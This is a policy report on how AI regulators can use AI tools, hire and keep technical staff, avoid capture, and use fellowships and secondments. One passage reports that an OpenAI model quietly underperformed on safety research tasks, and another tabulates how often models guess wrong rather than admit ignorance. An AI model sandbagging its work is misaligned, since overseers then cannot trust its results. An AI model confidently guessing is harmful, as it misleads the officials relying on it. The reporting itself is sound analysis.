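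An AI unit could use an assistant for similar work. The assistant could check whether a safety framework covers all ten matters that New York requires, pull every date out of an incident report, or compare two system cards and list the tests that the company dropped. An official can check each of these answers against the documents in minutes. Such tools might have helped enforce New York City's hiring law, where much of the missed work was routine checking.

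Relying on an AI assistant to judge whether a test was well designed is riskier, because an official who needs help with that question may not notice a wrong answer. Models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. In autumn 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis measured this as a share of all the questions each model failed to answer correctly. The right-hand column below applies these rates to an official who asks 100 questions, 20 of which the assistant can't answer correctly.

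| Model | Share guessed | Wrong answers among the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 12 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 10 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 2 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1 |

Models miss different numbers of questions, so the model with the lowest rate of wrong answers among its misses doesn't necessarily make the fewest mistakes. A model that missed only five questions would give about three wrong answers even at a rate of 59%. The test also measured knowledge of facts, and a model given the system card may do better. But an official with no other information should prefer an assistant that admits ignorance, because she then knows when to call a specialist.

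All four models come from companies that the regulator oversees. If officials used GPT-6.2 Astra to review an OpenAI incident report, their questions would pass through OpenAI's servers and could reveal what they suspected, unless a contract prevented the company from looking. OpenAI could also change the model during an investigation. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks, which resemble the work an AI regulator would give it.

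A regulator can avoid some of this by running a model with public weights on its own computers, though these models are less capable than the best ones. It could put the same question to models from two rival companies, but agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it seems, because developers train models on much of the same text and the models may share mistakes. Officials could also take the planted-flaw test once alone and once with an assistant, so the regulator could see whether the assistant helped them find more flaws and how often they accepted its mistakes.

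## Can governments hire and keep technical staff?

An AI regulator can't train an emergency planner to read an AI agent's logs before the next incident, so it has to recruit some people who already know how. The companies it oversees want the same people and pay them several times as much. Britain and the EU began building technical AI offices within a few months of each other, and Britain has hired far more specialists.

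### Four offices

| Office | Staff | Money | Can it compel companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 in July 2026 | €46.5 million, by a 2025 estimate | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | About 250 in August 2025, about 90 of them technical | £360 million of government backing, and £120 million more promised in October 2026 | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Fewer than AISI | About $10 million for 2026 | No |
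| New York's DIGIT | One announced full-time hire, a lawyer | Large developers share the cost | To file reports |

Estimates of how many of the AI Office's 145 people work on the most advanced models range from about 35 to more than 40. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the number in the unit that evaluates models at 36. The office's commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement.

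The EU AI Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 staff and intended to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer. Seven months after that deadline, it was still about 15 short of the planned total of about 160. In November 2025 it also wanted another 53 people to centralise enforcement (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). The Commission has now proposed 38 extra posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

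Outsiders think the office needs many more staff. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units, which now have 72 in total. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to a summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

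AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, according to its website. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its whole workforce at roughly 100, but that figure probably counts only technical staff. CAISI, which reviews models for the US Commerce Department, has much less money. Even if AISI had to spread its £360 million over ten years, it would have nearly five times as much to spend each year as CAISI has in 2026.

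The two offices with legal powers over companies have fewer technical staff than AISI, which has no such powers. Some of the reasons are particular to Brussels and New York, but it may also be easier for research institutes than for regulators to recruit scientists.

### Is the problem pay?

AISI pays more than the AI Office, though the gap is smaller than the advertised salaries suggest. Most of AISI's offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to the AI Security Institute's job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026). The AI Office's adverts in 2025 ranged from $55,000 to $120,000. At the New York Times's exchange rate, £145,000 is about $195,000, or 60% more than the AI Office's top advertised salary.

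Tax closes much of that gap. After British income tax and national insurance, someone on £145,000 would keep about £89,000, or $119,000, before pension contributions. EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, but they pay a lighter tax to the EU. If the EU's deductions took a fifth of $120,000, the specialist in Brussels would keep $96,000, and the one in London would take home about a quarter more.

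Both salaries are far below what AI companies offer. Transformer reports that technical workers at the top companies can easily earn seven figures. For someone who could earn $1 million, AISI's top ordinary salary is a pay cut of about 80%, and the AI Office's is a cut of 88%. Probably few people would accept the first and refuse the second because of the money. Pay probably matters more to an engineer choosing between a regulator and a bank or university, and most of the people a regulator needs face that choice.

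AISI pays more than normal civil-service rates by adding a "technical allowance" to a base salary. On a total of £145,000, the allowance is £70,395, nearly half. The government pays a pension contribution of almost 29%, but only on the base, so this costs it less than an ordinary salary of the same size. AISI also keeps its jobs outside the pay framework that covers other digital staff in government. The AI Office has no similar way to pay above the EU's fixed scales. In the United States, the ordinary federal pay scale reaches just under $200,000 in expensive cities, about the same as AISI's top salary, so CAISI seems more limited by its budget than by its pay scale.

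### Speed, passports and rules

Hiring at the AI Office can be slow. The European Commission closed applications for its 2027 enforcement jobs on 8 September 2026. Candidates had to fill in an application form and register separately in the EU's recruitment database. When a post becomes vacant, the Commission may invite the best matches to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview, or both, but it doesn't have to make an offer. Someone who applied at the deadline could wait four to 15 months, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its successor about two months apart.

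Governments lose good candidates when they hire slowly. Risto Uuk, who follows the office for the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while the office considered them. Nine months after applications closed for its lead scientific adviser, the office had still not filled the post, though it now lists one. AISI piloted "Class Approvals", which let it hire faster while keeping its usual interview standards, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, an interview with former AISI adviser Peter Wallich.

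Nationality also limits hiring. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, who must also know a second EU language (English counts as one). It also faces some political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface described the pool of European AI talent as very small, and many of those people have moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsors their visas.

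British government rules can make technical staff harder to hire and can cause problems once they start. AISI's August job advert required a security clearance that normally needs five years of residence, although its careers page gives a minimum of two years for the same level. Wallich thinks clearance rules can stop foreign experts from sharing what they know in classified discussions. He also thinks rigid promotion structures frustrate staff and name-blind applications can make it harder to spot people with rare skills. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, credits its success partly to a design that freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

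Nobody has measured how much each of these obstacles matters. At least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025. They had already got through the slow hiring process and met the citizenship requirement, so those obstacles cannot explain why they left. Better pay, the work itself or life in London could explain it. Two people are too few to show which obstacles matter most, and the AI Office's safety unit has also recruited Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI and Simon Möller from Google.

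On my reading of the record, the cheapest changes should probably come first. Faster hiring decisions would cost the EU little, and so would accepting more nationalities, though that might require a change to its staff rules. Matching AISI's allowances would help the EU compete for mid-career engineers. Neither body can match what the companies pay.

### Why people come, and whether they stay

Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to The New York Times, and some describe the job as a "tour of duty". AISI offers them access to models before release, plenty of computing power, and freedom to publish. Enforcing a law is different work, and a specialist at the AI Office may spend months on one company's file without being able to discuss it with anyone outside. Uuk pointed out that AISI staff can concentrate on advanced models without being part of a regulatory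 system. AISI's success is therefore a doubtful guide to what the AI Office could do with the same pay and rules.

People hired for a tour of duty also leave. AISI's careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Neither AISI nor the AI Office publishes how long its technical staff stay, which would be the most useful figure here. The AI Office's new recruits can stay for at most six years, on contracts that initially run for one. American bank examiners train for about three years. If AI supervisors needed as long, the office would get at most three years of fully trained work from each recruit.

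Evidence from banking also suggests that now is a bad time for governments to rely on loyalty to keep technical staff. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators through a large collection of CVs posted online. More regulators left for private jobs when banks were doing well, and the better educated stayed for shorter periods. AI companies are doing extremely well, and their recruiters presumably know which AISI staff are skilled at breaking into models.

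Special arrangements also depend on political support. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up the department that housed AISI and gave responsibility for the institute to an AI Taskforce that reports to him, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). AISI has benefited so far. The October budget included the extra £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports.

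### Learning by supervising

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that a regulator can develop some of its own expertise, rather than bringing it all in from outside, if the law gives it the job of supervision. He defines *supervision* as continuing oversight in which officials can see a company's internal information without opening a formal investigation and have discretion to act on what they find. Bank supervisors, for example, read internal risk assessments, interview staff at every level, review new products before launch, and ask for changes when something worries them.

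Supervisors who read a developer's internal test reports every month learn what ordinary results look like and can notice when a test disappears from the list. An official who sees only one system card per model doesn't have that opportunity.

Under Wills's plan, the law would let companies do certain things, such as training a model above a compute threshold, only if they submitted to supervision. At first, supervisors would mainly collect regular reports and pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. He thinks this suits AI because nobody yet knows which detailed rules to write. He also lists serious drawbacks, including arbitrary decisions, uncertainty for companies, a regulator that keeps widening its remit, and a new target for hackers who want the companies'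 secrets.

In the case of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a supervisor who met OpenAI's teams every week might have connected the agents' notes, which one team had seen in May, with the July outage. But the supervisor would have had to hear about the notes, and OpenAI's own managers had not put the facts together even though they were entitled to ask.

The closest model is the Federal Reserve, which in 2014 assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest American bank groups. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015), by economists at the New York Fed, describes their work. The teams spend much of their time on the banks' daily, weekly and monthly reports, and they meet bank staff from the board down. They typically ask how a manager became comfortable with a decision.

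Teams of that size for five frontier developers would need 75 to 100 people. The AI Office's safety and compliance units have 72, or 110 if it fills all 38 posts proposed for them, and the compliance unit has plenty of other work. The EU could therefore just about copy the Fed's approach for a handful of companies if those units did little else, but DIGIT couldn't do so for even one company.

### Does closer supervision make companies safer?

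Comparing supervised banks with unsupervised ones reveals little about whether supervision makes banks safer, because supervisors pay most attention to banks that already worry them. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using the Fed's division of the country into 12 districts. Supervisors in each district spend extra hours on its largest banks, so a bank that is among the largest in its district gets more attention than an almost identical bank that is not among the largest in another, for reasons unrelated to its risk.

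The banks that received more attention from supervisors made less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns. They also grew as fast and earned as much as the similar banks they were compared with. This is good evidence that supervision works, though it doesn't cover the very largest banks, which have no close match.

A supervisor's attitude also matters. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied American banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule, so that both rate the same bank and neither chooses the timing. Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners. More banks failed where state examiners were especially lenient by comparison. The difference in leniency came partly from resources and partly from the weight state examiners gave to the local economy. The study found no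 sign that examiners' hopes of a job in banking explained it. The result may matter for California, whose officials oversee companies that pay a good deal of the state's taxes.

Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to the Fed's own review. The supervisors did not at first grasp how serious the weaknesses were, and when they did, they moved too slowly. Banking also has agreed measures of risk and long records of failure. Supervisors of AI would have neither, so the benefit of supervision would probably be smaller at first.

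### How capture happens

Regulatory capture is a greater concern in supervision than in ordinary rule enforcement, because supervisors use their own judgement, often in private, and deal with the same company staff for years. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* distinguishes capture through money and careers, through a shared culture, and through control of information.

The best-known worry is the *revolving door*, the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it oversees. Researchers have found that it can make officials either more lenient or tougher. An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it, but a company may prefer to hire an official who has proved formidable, which would give officials a reason to be tough.

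*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how tough enforcement was by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal charges followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, the prospect of a private career was associated with tougher enforcement, though there were some signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

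Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and focused on those who later went to work for companies they had rated. Measured against other agencies' ratings of the same companies, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings in the period before they moved, but not those of the other companies they covered.

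The two results are consistent because the employers were different. SEC lawyers typically move to law firms, which want good litigators and were not the targets of their cases, whereas the analysts moved to the companies they were judging. A technical specialist who leaves an AI regulator is in the analysts' position, because the obvious employers are the handful of companies whose models she has been assessing. However, a supervisor rarely decides alone, and colleagues may notice if one of them keeps arguing for the same company.

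Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms became less risky, by market and accounting measures, in the quarter after they hired a former regulator. The firms seem to have hired them for their knowledge of how to manage risk. That is reassuring about what former regulators do in their new jobs, but it doesn't show how they behaved as regulators. Lucca and colleagues found that more people moved between regulators and banks, in both directions, when enforcement was intense, which is hard to explain if banks were rewarding leniency. But von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later joined the industry became more favourable to it during their last year in office.

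Shares in AI companies create a more direct conflict of interest. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining AISI. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. Specialists hired from AI companies may also own shares, and a regulator that doesn't require them to sell will have staff who stand to gain financially when it doesn't act.

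A shared outlook between regulators and the firms they oversee is harder to police because it can develop without anyone intending it. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks and avoided disagreement, and one person told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. The New York Fed responded by hiring more expert examiners. It fired one of them, Carmen Segarra, after seven months. She said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman Sachs, which the New York Fed denied, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Secret recordings she made at work suggested that at least some of her colleagues were still reluctant to confront the bank.

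People willing to give up most of their income to work on AI safety in government tend to know, and often used to work with, the safety staff at AI companies. AISI lists leaders who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their willingness to earn less may make such people harder to influence with money, but they may still be inclined to trust a former colleague's assurance that a test was thorough.

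The form of capture most evident at AISI is dependence on companies for information. It cannot require companies to give it access to a model, and its researchers don't learn how the models they test were trained. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos Preview. By the autumn Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to a Financial Times report cited in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. This dependence gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It doesn't appear to have become lenient, since it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, but it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't fully check. The AI Office can compel access, which makes it less vulnerable to this kind of capture than an institute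 with many more experts.

### What might limit capture

Cooling-off periods bar officials from joining a company they oversaw until a year or more after they leave. This gives officials less reason to go easy on a possible future employer, but it also makes the job less attractive. Suppose a specialist plans to spend three years in government at a fifth of her market pay. If a one-year ban keeps her on similar pay elsewhere, she has four years of low pay instead of three, and the income she gives up rises by a third.

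Some American officials accept lower pay to avoid restrictions like these. Federal employees whose base salary passes a certain level may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found in federal payroll records that an unusual number of salaries sat just below that level. In the agencies with the most power over well-paid industries, about a third of the regulators affected gave up around 5% of their potential pay to stay under it. These regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules. People who avoid a restriction this mild would presumably hesitate to take a job that completely banned them from joining an AI company afterward.

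Barring former officials only from working for the company they supervised would probably bring most of the benefits of a broader ban with fewer drawbacks. The regulator could keep paying their salaries while the ban lasted. A narrow ban works best if each official belongs to a team that supervises one company, as at the Fed.

If supervisors rotate between companies, the ban has to cover more of the industry, and they soon have nowhere left in it to work. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, lists remedies from banking, including moving supervisors to a different institution at least every five years. In a team of 20, that means replacing four people a year. If each newcomer took a year to learn how a company builds and tests its models, a fifth of the team would always be learning.

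That drawback seems acceptable if officials rotate within the subject. An official who moves from the team overseeing OpenAI to the one overseeing Google can still use most of what she knows. The AI Office's six-year limit is closer to the rotation that left Japan's nuclear regulator short of expertise before Fukushima, because it makes staff leave the office altogether.

Some remedies require less technical knowledge. In a *horizontal examination*, supervisors compare several companies on one question, such as how much time and money each allowed its testers for hacking evaluations. A supervisor used to one developer's habits can then see that a rival does twice as much, and regulators depend less on any single company's account. Regulators can also ask colleagues from another agency to review a team's decisions, or have one team member argue the case against the company at each important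 meeting, which might have helped the quieter staff whom Beim interviewed.

Levies on industry can solve the budget problem. A hundred supervisors at a full cost of $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year. Split equally among five developers, that is $6 million each, which is at most 1.2% of revenue for a company just above New York's $500 million revenue threshold and almost nothing for the largest. DIGIT can already divide its costs among large developers, so a lack of money needn't keep it small.

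A regulator funded by the companies it oversees may come to see them as customers. Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, had supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Banks could choose their regulator by changing the kind of charter they held, and Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, had switched to that office in 2007. Congress later abolished the office. If five developers shared DIGIT's costs equally, each would supply 20%, a larger share than Washington Mutual's, but they can't choose a different regulator for New York.

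According to von Knebel, the fees drug companies pay the FDA have coincided with faster approvals and more safety withdrawals, even though those companies can't choose their regulator either. The FDA negotiates its review deadlines with the industry whenever Congress renews the fees. New York could avoid such negotiations by writing the formula for each developer's share into law and keeping deadlines for reviewing reports out of any discussion of money.

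## What have secondments and technology fellowships delivered?

A regulator that can't match AI companies' pay may still be able to borrow technical staff for a year or two. A *secondment* is a temporary posting from a company, university or other public body, after which the person usually returns. A *technology fellowship* places a technically trained person in government for a fixed term, often with funding from a foundation or scientific society. The NASA engineers who examined Toyota's electronics were on loan, and AI regulators will probably need that kind of help more often.

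### How the main schemes work

Most staff loans to the US government are made under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and certain nonprofits, but not from ordinary companies. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, a loan typically lasts two years, and the borrowed person remains an employee of the home organisation but may be subject to some federal ethics rules. The agency and the home organisation negotiate who pays. Agencies check candidates for conflicts of interest, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

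Federal staff can also be lent to state governments. GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989) describes the Act's original purpose as strengthening the staff of state and local governments. A federal model tester could therefore spend two years at New York's DIGIT or with California's state government, with no company or foundation involved. However, the Commerce Department's testing centre is small and may not want to lend anyone to a state.

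Other schemes do their own recruiting. The counts below come from Nextgov's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026), Kuang's *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (2026), FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) and Ogar's *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)* (2026).

| Scheme | Who pays | Length | Where people work | Latest figure |
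|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans under the 1970 Act | Agency and home organisation, by negotiation | Usually two years | Mostly federal agencies | No complete count |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Federal government | One year | Ten agencies | 17 people in 2026 |
| US Digital Corps, for people early in their careers | Federal government | Two years | 21 agencies | 71 finished in 2026 |
| US Tech Force, also mostly early-career | Federal government | Two years | Federal agencies | About 500 at work in November 2026 |
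| Horizon Fellowship | A nonprofit, with donors' money | Up to two years | Congress, agencies, think tanks | More than 100 fellows and alumni |

The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973 and later began placing them in federal agencies, usually for a year at a time. Scientific societies pay for many of the congressional places, and agencies pay for their own. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, with funding from foundations.

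The Horizon Fellowship is the scheme most concerned with AI. Fellows train part-time for about three months, learning how the federal government works and how to write memos. They then approach potential host offices and start work once one makes an offer. Horizon pays their salaries, and the host office directs their work. For 2027 it offers $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to those with at least three years' experience or a PhD, and $190,000 or more to fellows in a new senior grade. With benefits and allowances, a mid-level fellow costs Horizon roughly $150,000 in the first year. According to Opportunity Desk, Horizon also began recruiting experienced people in 2026 for an "AI Rapid Response Fellowship", which places them in executive-branch offices that work on AI security.

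A host agency can give a fellow a lot of influence without giving her the final decision, but how much authority she may hold isn't always clear. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to improve its guidance on when people on loan may supervise federal employees (Federal Times, 2022).

The European Commission uses seconded national experts, most of them civil servants from the member states. Their home employer keeps paying their salary, the Commission adds an allowance, and the posting can ordinarily last up to four years. These experts assist permanent officials and can't make commitments for the Commission on their own. That limit makes sense for the AI Office, where a French official might be asked to help assess Mistral, France's leading AI company. In Britain, the government announced in July 2025 that Meta would put $1 million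 into a fellowship, run through the Alan Turing Institute, to bring AI engineers into government for a year. Their job was to build tools for the government, and Meta's funding would be much harder to defend if they were judging Meta's safety tests.

### Getting people through the door

Recent US hiring drives have brought in hundreds of people, though more slowly than planned. In October 2023 President Biden ordered agencies to recruit AI specialists. They had hired 150 by April 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, and about 250 within a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

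The Trump administration launched Tech Force in December 2025 and wanted 1,000 people in the first group. By May 2026 it had hired about 200, but only ten had started work. FedScoop reported about 60 at work in June and about 500 in mid-November, when Scott Kupor, who heads OPM, said the programme was "going really well". Kupor had earlier described federal hiring as a "heavyweight process". Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that OPM also had to clear up confusion among agencies about the usual rules, which include priority for laid-off federal employees. Such rules have good reasons behind them, but they slow down a scheme whose appeal is speed.

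A state regulator that wanted a fellow in place for its first incident report would have to start early. A Horizon fellow who applied by the August 2026 deadline would typically begin in the summer of 2027, some months after New York's reporting duty takes effect.

The length of the posting matters as much as the wait. If a new fellow needs three months to get access to systems and learn the law, and spends the last two handing over and looking for a job, a one-year posting leaves seven months of full work and a two-year posting leaves 19. The two-year posting costs twice as much but provides almost three times as much useful time.

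### Do they stay?

Most of the schemes' evidence of success is that people stay in public service. The Digital Corps reports that 87% of the 71 fellows who finished in 2026 (about 62 people) were moving into full-time government jobs. GSA, which runs the corps, reported a two-year retention rate of 97% for the first class, which started in 2022. The two figures aren't comparable because the 97% was published as that class graduated, so it can only cover retention during the fellowship, while the 87% covers what fellows did next.

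According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, every fellow who had finished the Horizon programme stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge advises donors and was recommending Horizon to them. "Policy" here includes think tanks, so a fellow could be counted without ever working for a regulator.

Even so, these figures are high, and they weaken the common objection that fellows come to Washington to improve their CVs. They are weaker evidence of the fellowship's own effect, because Horizon looks for people who would accept public-sector pay in the long run and who might have joined the government anyway. A scheme could estimate its effect by comparing the careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place with those of applicants who narrowly got one.

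Fellows who stay in government may also leave the office that needs their skills. A November 2026 bill in the House of Representatives would give federal technology fellows a faster route into permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). That would help an AI regulator mainly if its own budget had a permanent post for the fellow.

### Do they improve decisions?

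Evidence on this is much thinner, partly because those in charge of the largest scheme don't collect it. In 2022 GAO found that OPM lacked the information to know how agencies were using personnel loans to fill skills gaps. GAO asked OPM to collect complete figures, but OPM declined, arguing that new reporting requirements would be burdensome and might discourage agencies from using the loans, according to Federal Times. A total does exist for 1984 to 1988, when 36 agencies made 3,996 loan agreements, or about 800 a year.

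Auditors have looked more closely at cost and administration. HUD OIG, the inspector general's office at the US housing department, examined the department's staff loans after finding problems with two of them. It concluded that the department had not effectively negotiated, executed or managed its agreements. A small AI office with no experience of such agreements could easily make the same mistakes.

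The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, has the most experience. It has long borrowed professors to help choose which projects to support, so its temporary staff do work that requires judgement. In 2013 its inspector general calculated that the 184 full-time people on loan in 2012 had cost $6.7 million more than permanent employees would have, or about $36,000 each. GAO, however, has described staff loans as cheaper than other ways of gaining expertise. Both can be true, because the cost depends on the person's home salary and how much of it the agency reimburses. A regulator that borrowed a machine learning professor at full cost would probably pay more than it would for a permanent employee, as the NSF did.

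Professors on loan to the NSF come from universities that apply for its money. The NSF can manage this conflict of interest by keeping each professor away from their own university's applications, since hundreds of other universities apply. A frontier AI regulator oversees only a handful of companies. If there were five developers and a borrowed expert had ties to two, she would be barred from work on 40% of them.

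Some fellows have improved oversight. Two Digital Corps fellows worked on the US organ transplant network, where contractors run much of the system and the government is meant to supervise them. The fellows built a public dashboard that tracked how often organs went to patients out of the proper order, and they moved patient safety data from the contractors' systems to the government's own for the first time. Kuang, who directs the corps, credits the dashboard with a fall in out-of-order transplants, but he has an interest in saying so and gives no figures. The value of the data transfer can be judged without statistics, because it gave officials data that the contractors they supervise no longer controlled. Officials lacked such data in several of the worst regulatory failures, including the 737 MAX and Fukushima.

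A fellow's effect on staff judgement would be harder to see than a dashboard. An AI office could look for it by giving its staff the planted-flaw test before a fellow arrives and again six months after she leaves. If they scored higher the second time, she probably taught them something.

### Plenty of advisers, few inspectors

Known placements tend to be with people who write policy. The Washington Examiner counted 15 Horizon fellows in congressional offices, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). Others went to the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House and think tanks. One worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces limits on exports of advanced chips, but researched how export controls might reduce risks from AI and biology. The Presidential Innovation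 Fellows mostly help agencies build or buy technology.

Legislatures need the help. As of October 2026, no House member appeared to have anyone on their personal staff who worked only on AI. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office*, reports that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first, as a fellow.

Fellows' success in Congress is weak evidence that they would do well at DIGIT or the AI Office, because advising a senator and inspecting a company use technical knowledge differently. A good briefing on how models work can serve many members of Congress for a year, while an inspector has to read one company's logs, keep what she learns confidential, and perhaps defend her reading against the company's lawyers. The current fellowship project closest to DIGIT's work may be one for the 2026 Presidential Innovation Fellows, who are helping to implement a federal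 law that requires operators of vital infrastructure to report cyberattacks. They will have to decide what a report should contain and how officials should sort the reports, and DIGIT faces the same problems.

### Who is paying for the advice?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through Horizon. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. The three senators leading work on AI under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

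The critics had different concerns about the funding. Some thought the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would constrain companies now. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, argued in letters to four agencies, including one to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), that AI companies were using staff on loan to advance an anti-competitive agenda. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that people with ties to an industry were helping to write its rules.

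Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon takes no policy positions, that it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes, and that the host and the fellow decide on the work. He added that people who have worked at AI companies are sometimes those companies' sharpest critics. The Washington Examiner, whose coverage is hostile to Horizon, reported that some fellows have since published essays arguing against apocalyptic views of AI and against heavy regulation.

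The reporting shows that donors paid people who worked on subjects the donors cared about. It doesn't show donors instructing fellows, or fellows changing laws at a donor's request. For example, Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. His office didn't answer when asked whether the fellow had helped write the bill, and he might well have wanted it anyway.

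But a foundation can influence an understaffed office without giving orders, because paying for specialists in some subjects and not others affects which questions the office can answer well. Horizon's fundraising rules don't address this, and the same problem arises in any scheme with outside money. The source of the money matters more in an enforcement office than in a legislature, because hardly anyone sees an official decide not to pursue an incident. A senator with a biased adviser can hear from others, and voters can see the bill.

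It also helps to check who ultimately paid a secondee's salary. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, was on loan from a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Critics pointed out that Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic, and that Buchanan helped to design limits on chip exports that Anthropic later supported. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary every month, so the donor wasn't paying for his time in the White House. Buchanan said that he followed the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.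 He no longer profits personally from the shares, but his charity still gains when Anthropic does, so some reason for suspicion remains.

Conflicts of interest are a sharper problem when AI companies lend the staff. FedScoop reports that Tech Force's partner companies are to provide training and lend some of their own employees for temporary government roles. The 29 partners that OPM named at the launch include OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Google's public-sector arm and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. Under federal criminal law, an executive-branch employee can't take part in a particular matter that would affect the finances of her employer, or of a company where she has arranged a future job, unless she gets a waiver. An OpenAI engineer who had been promised her old job back therefore couldn't review an OpenAI incident. A careful regulator would also keep her off Google's incidents, because a finding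 against a rival could help OpenAI. She might have to stay out of some rule-making too, since a rule that covers only five companies is close to a decision about each of them.

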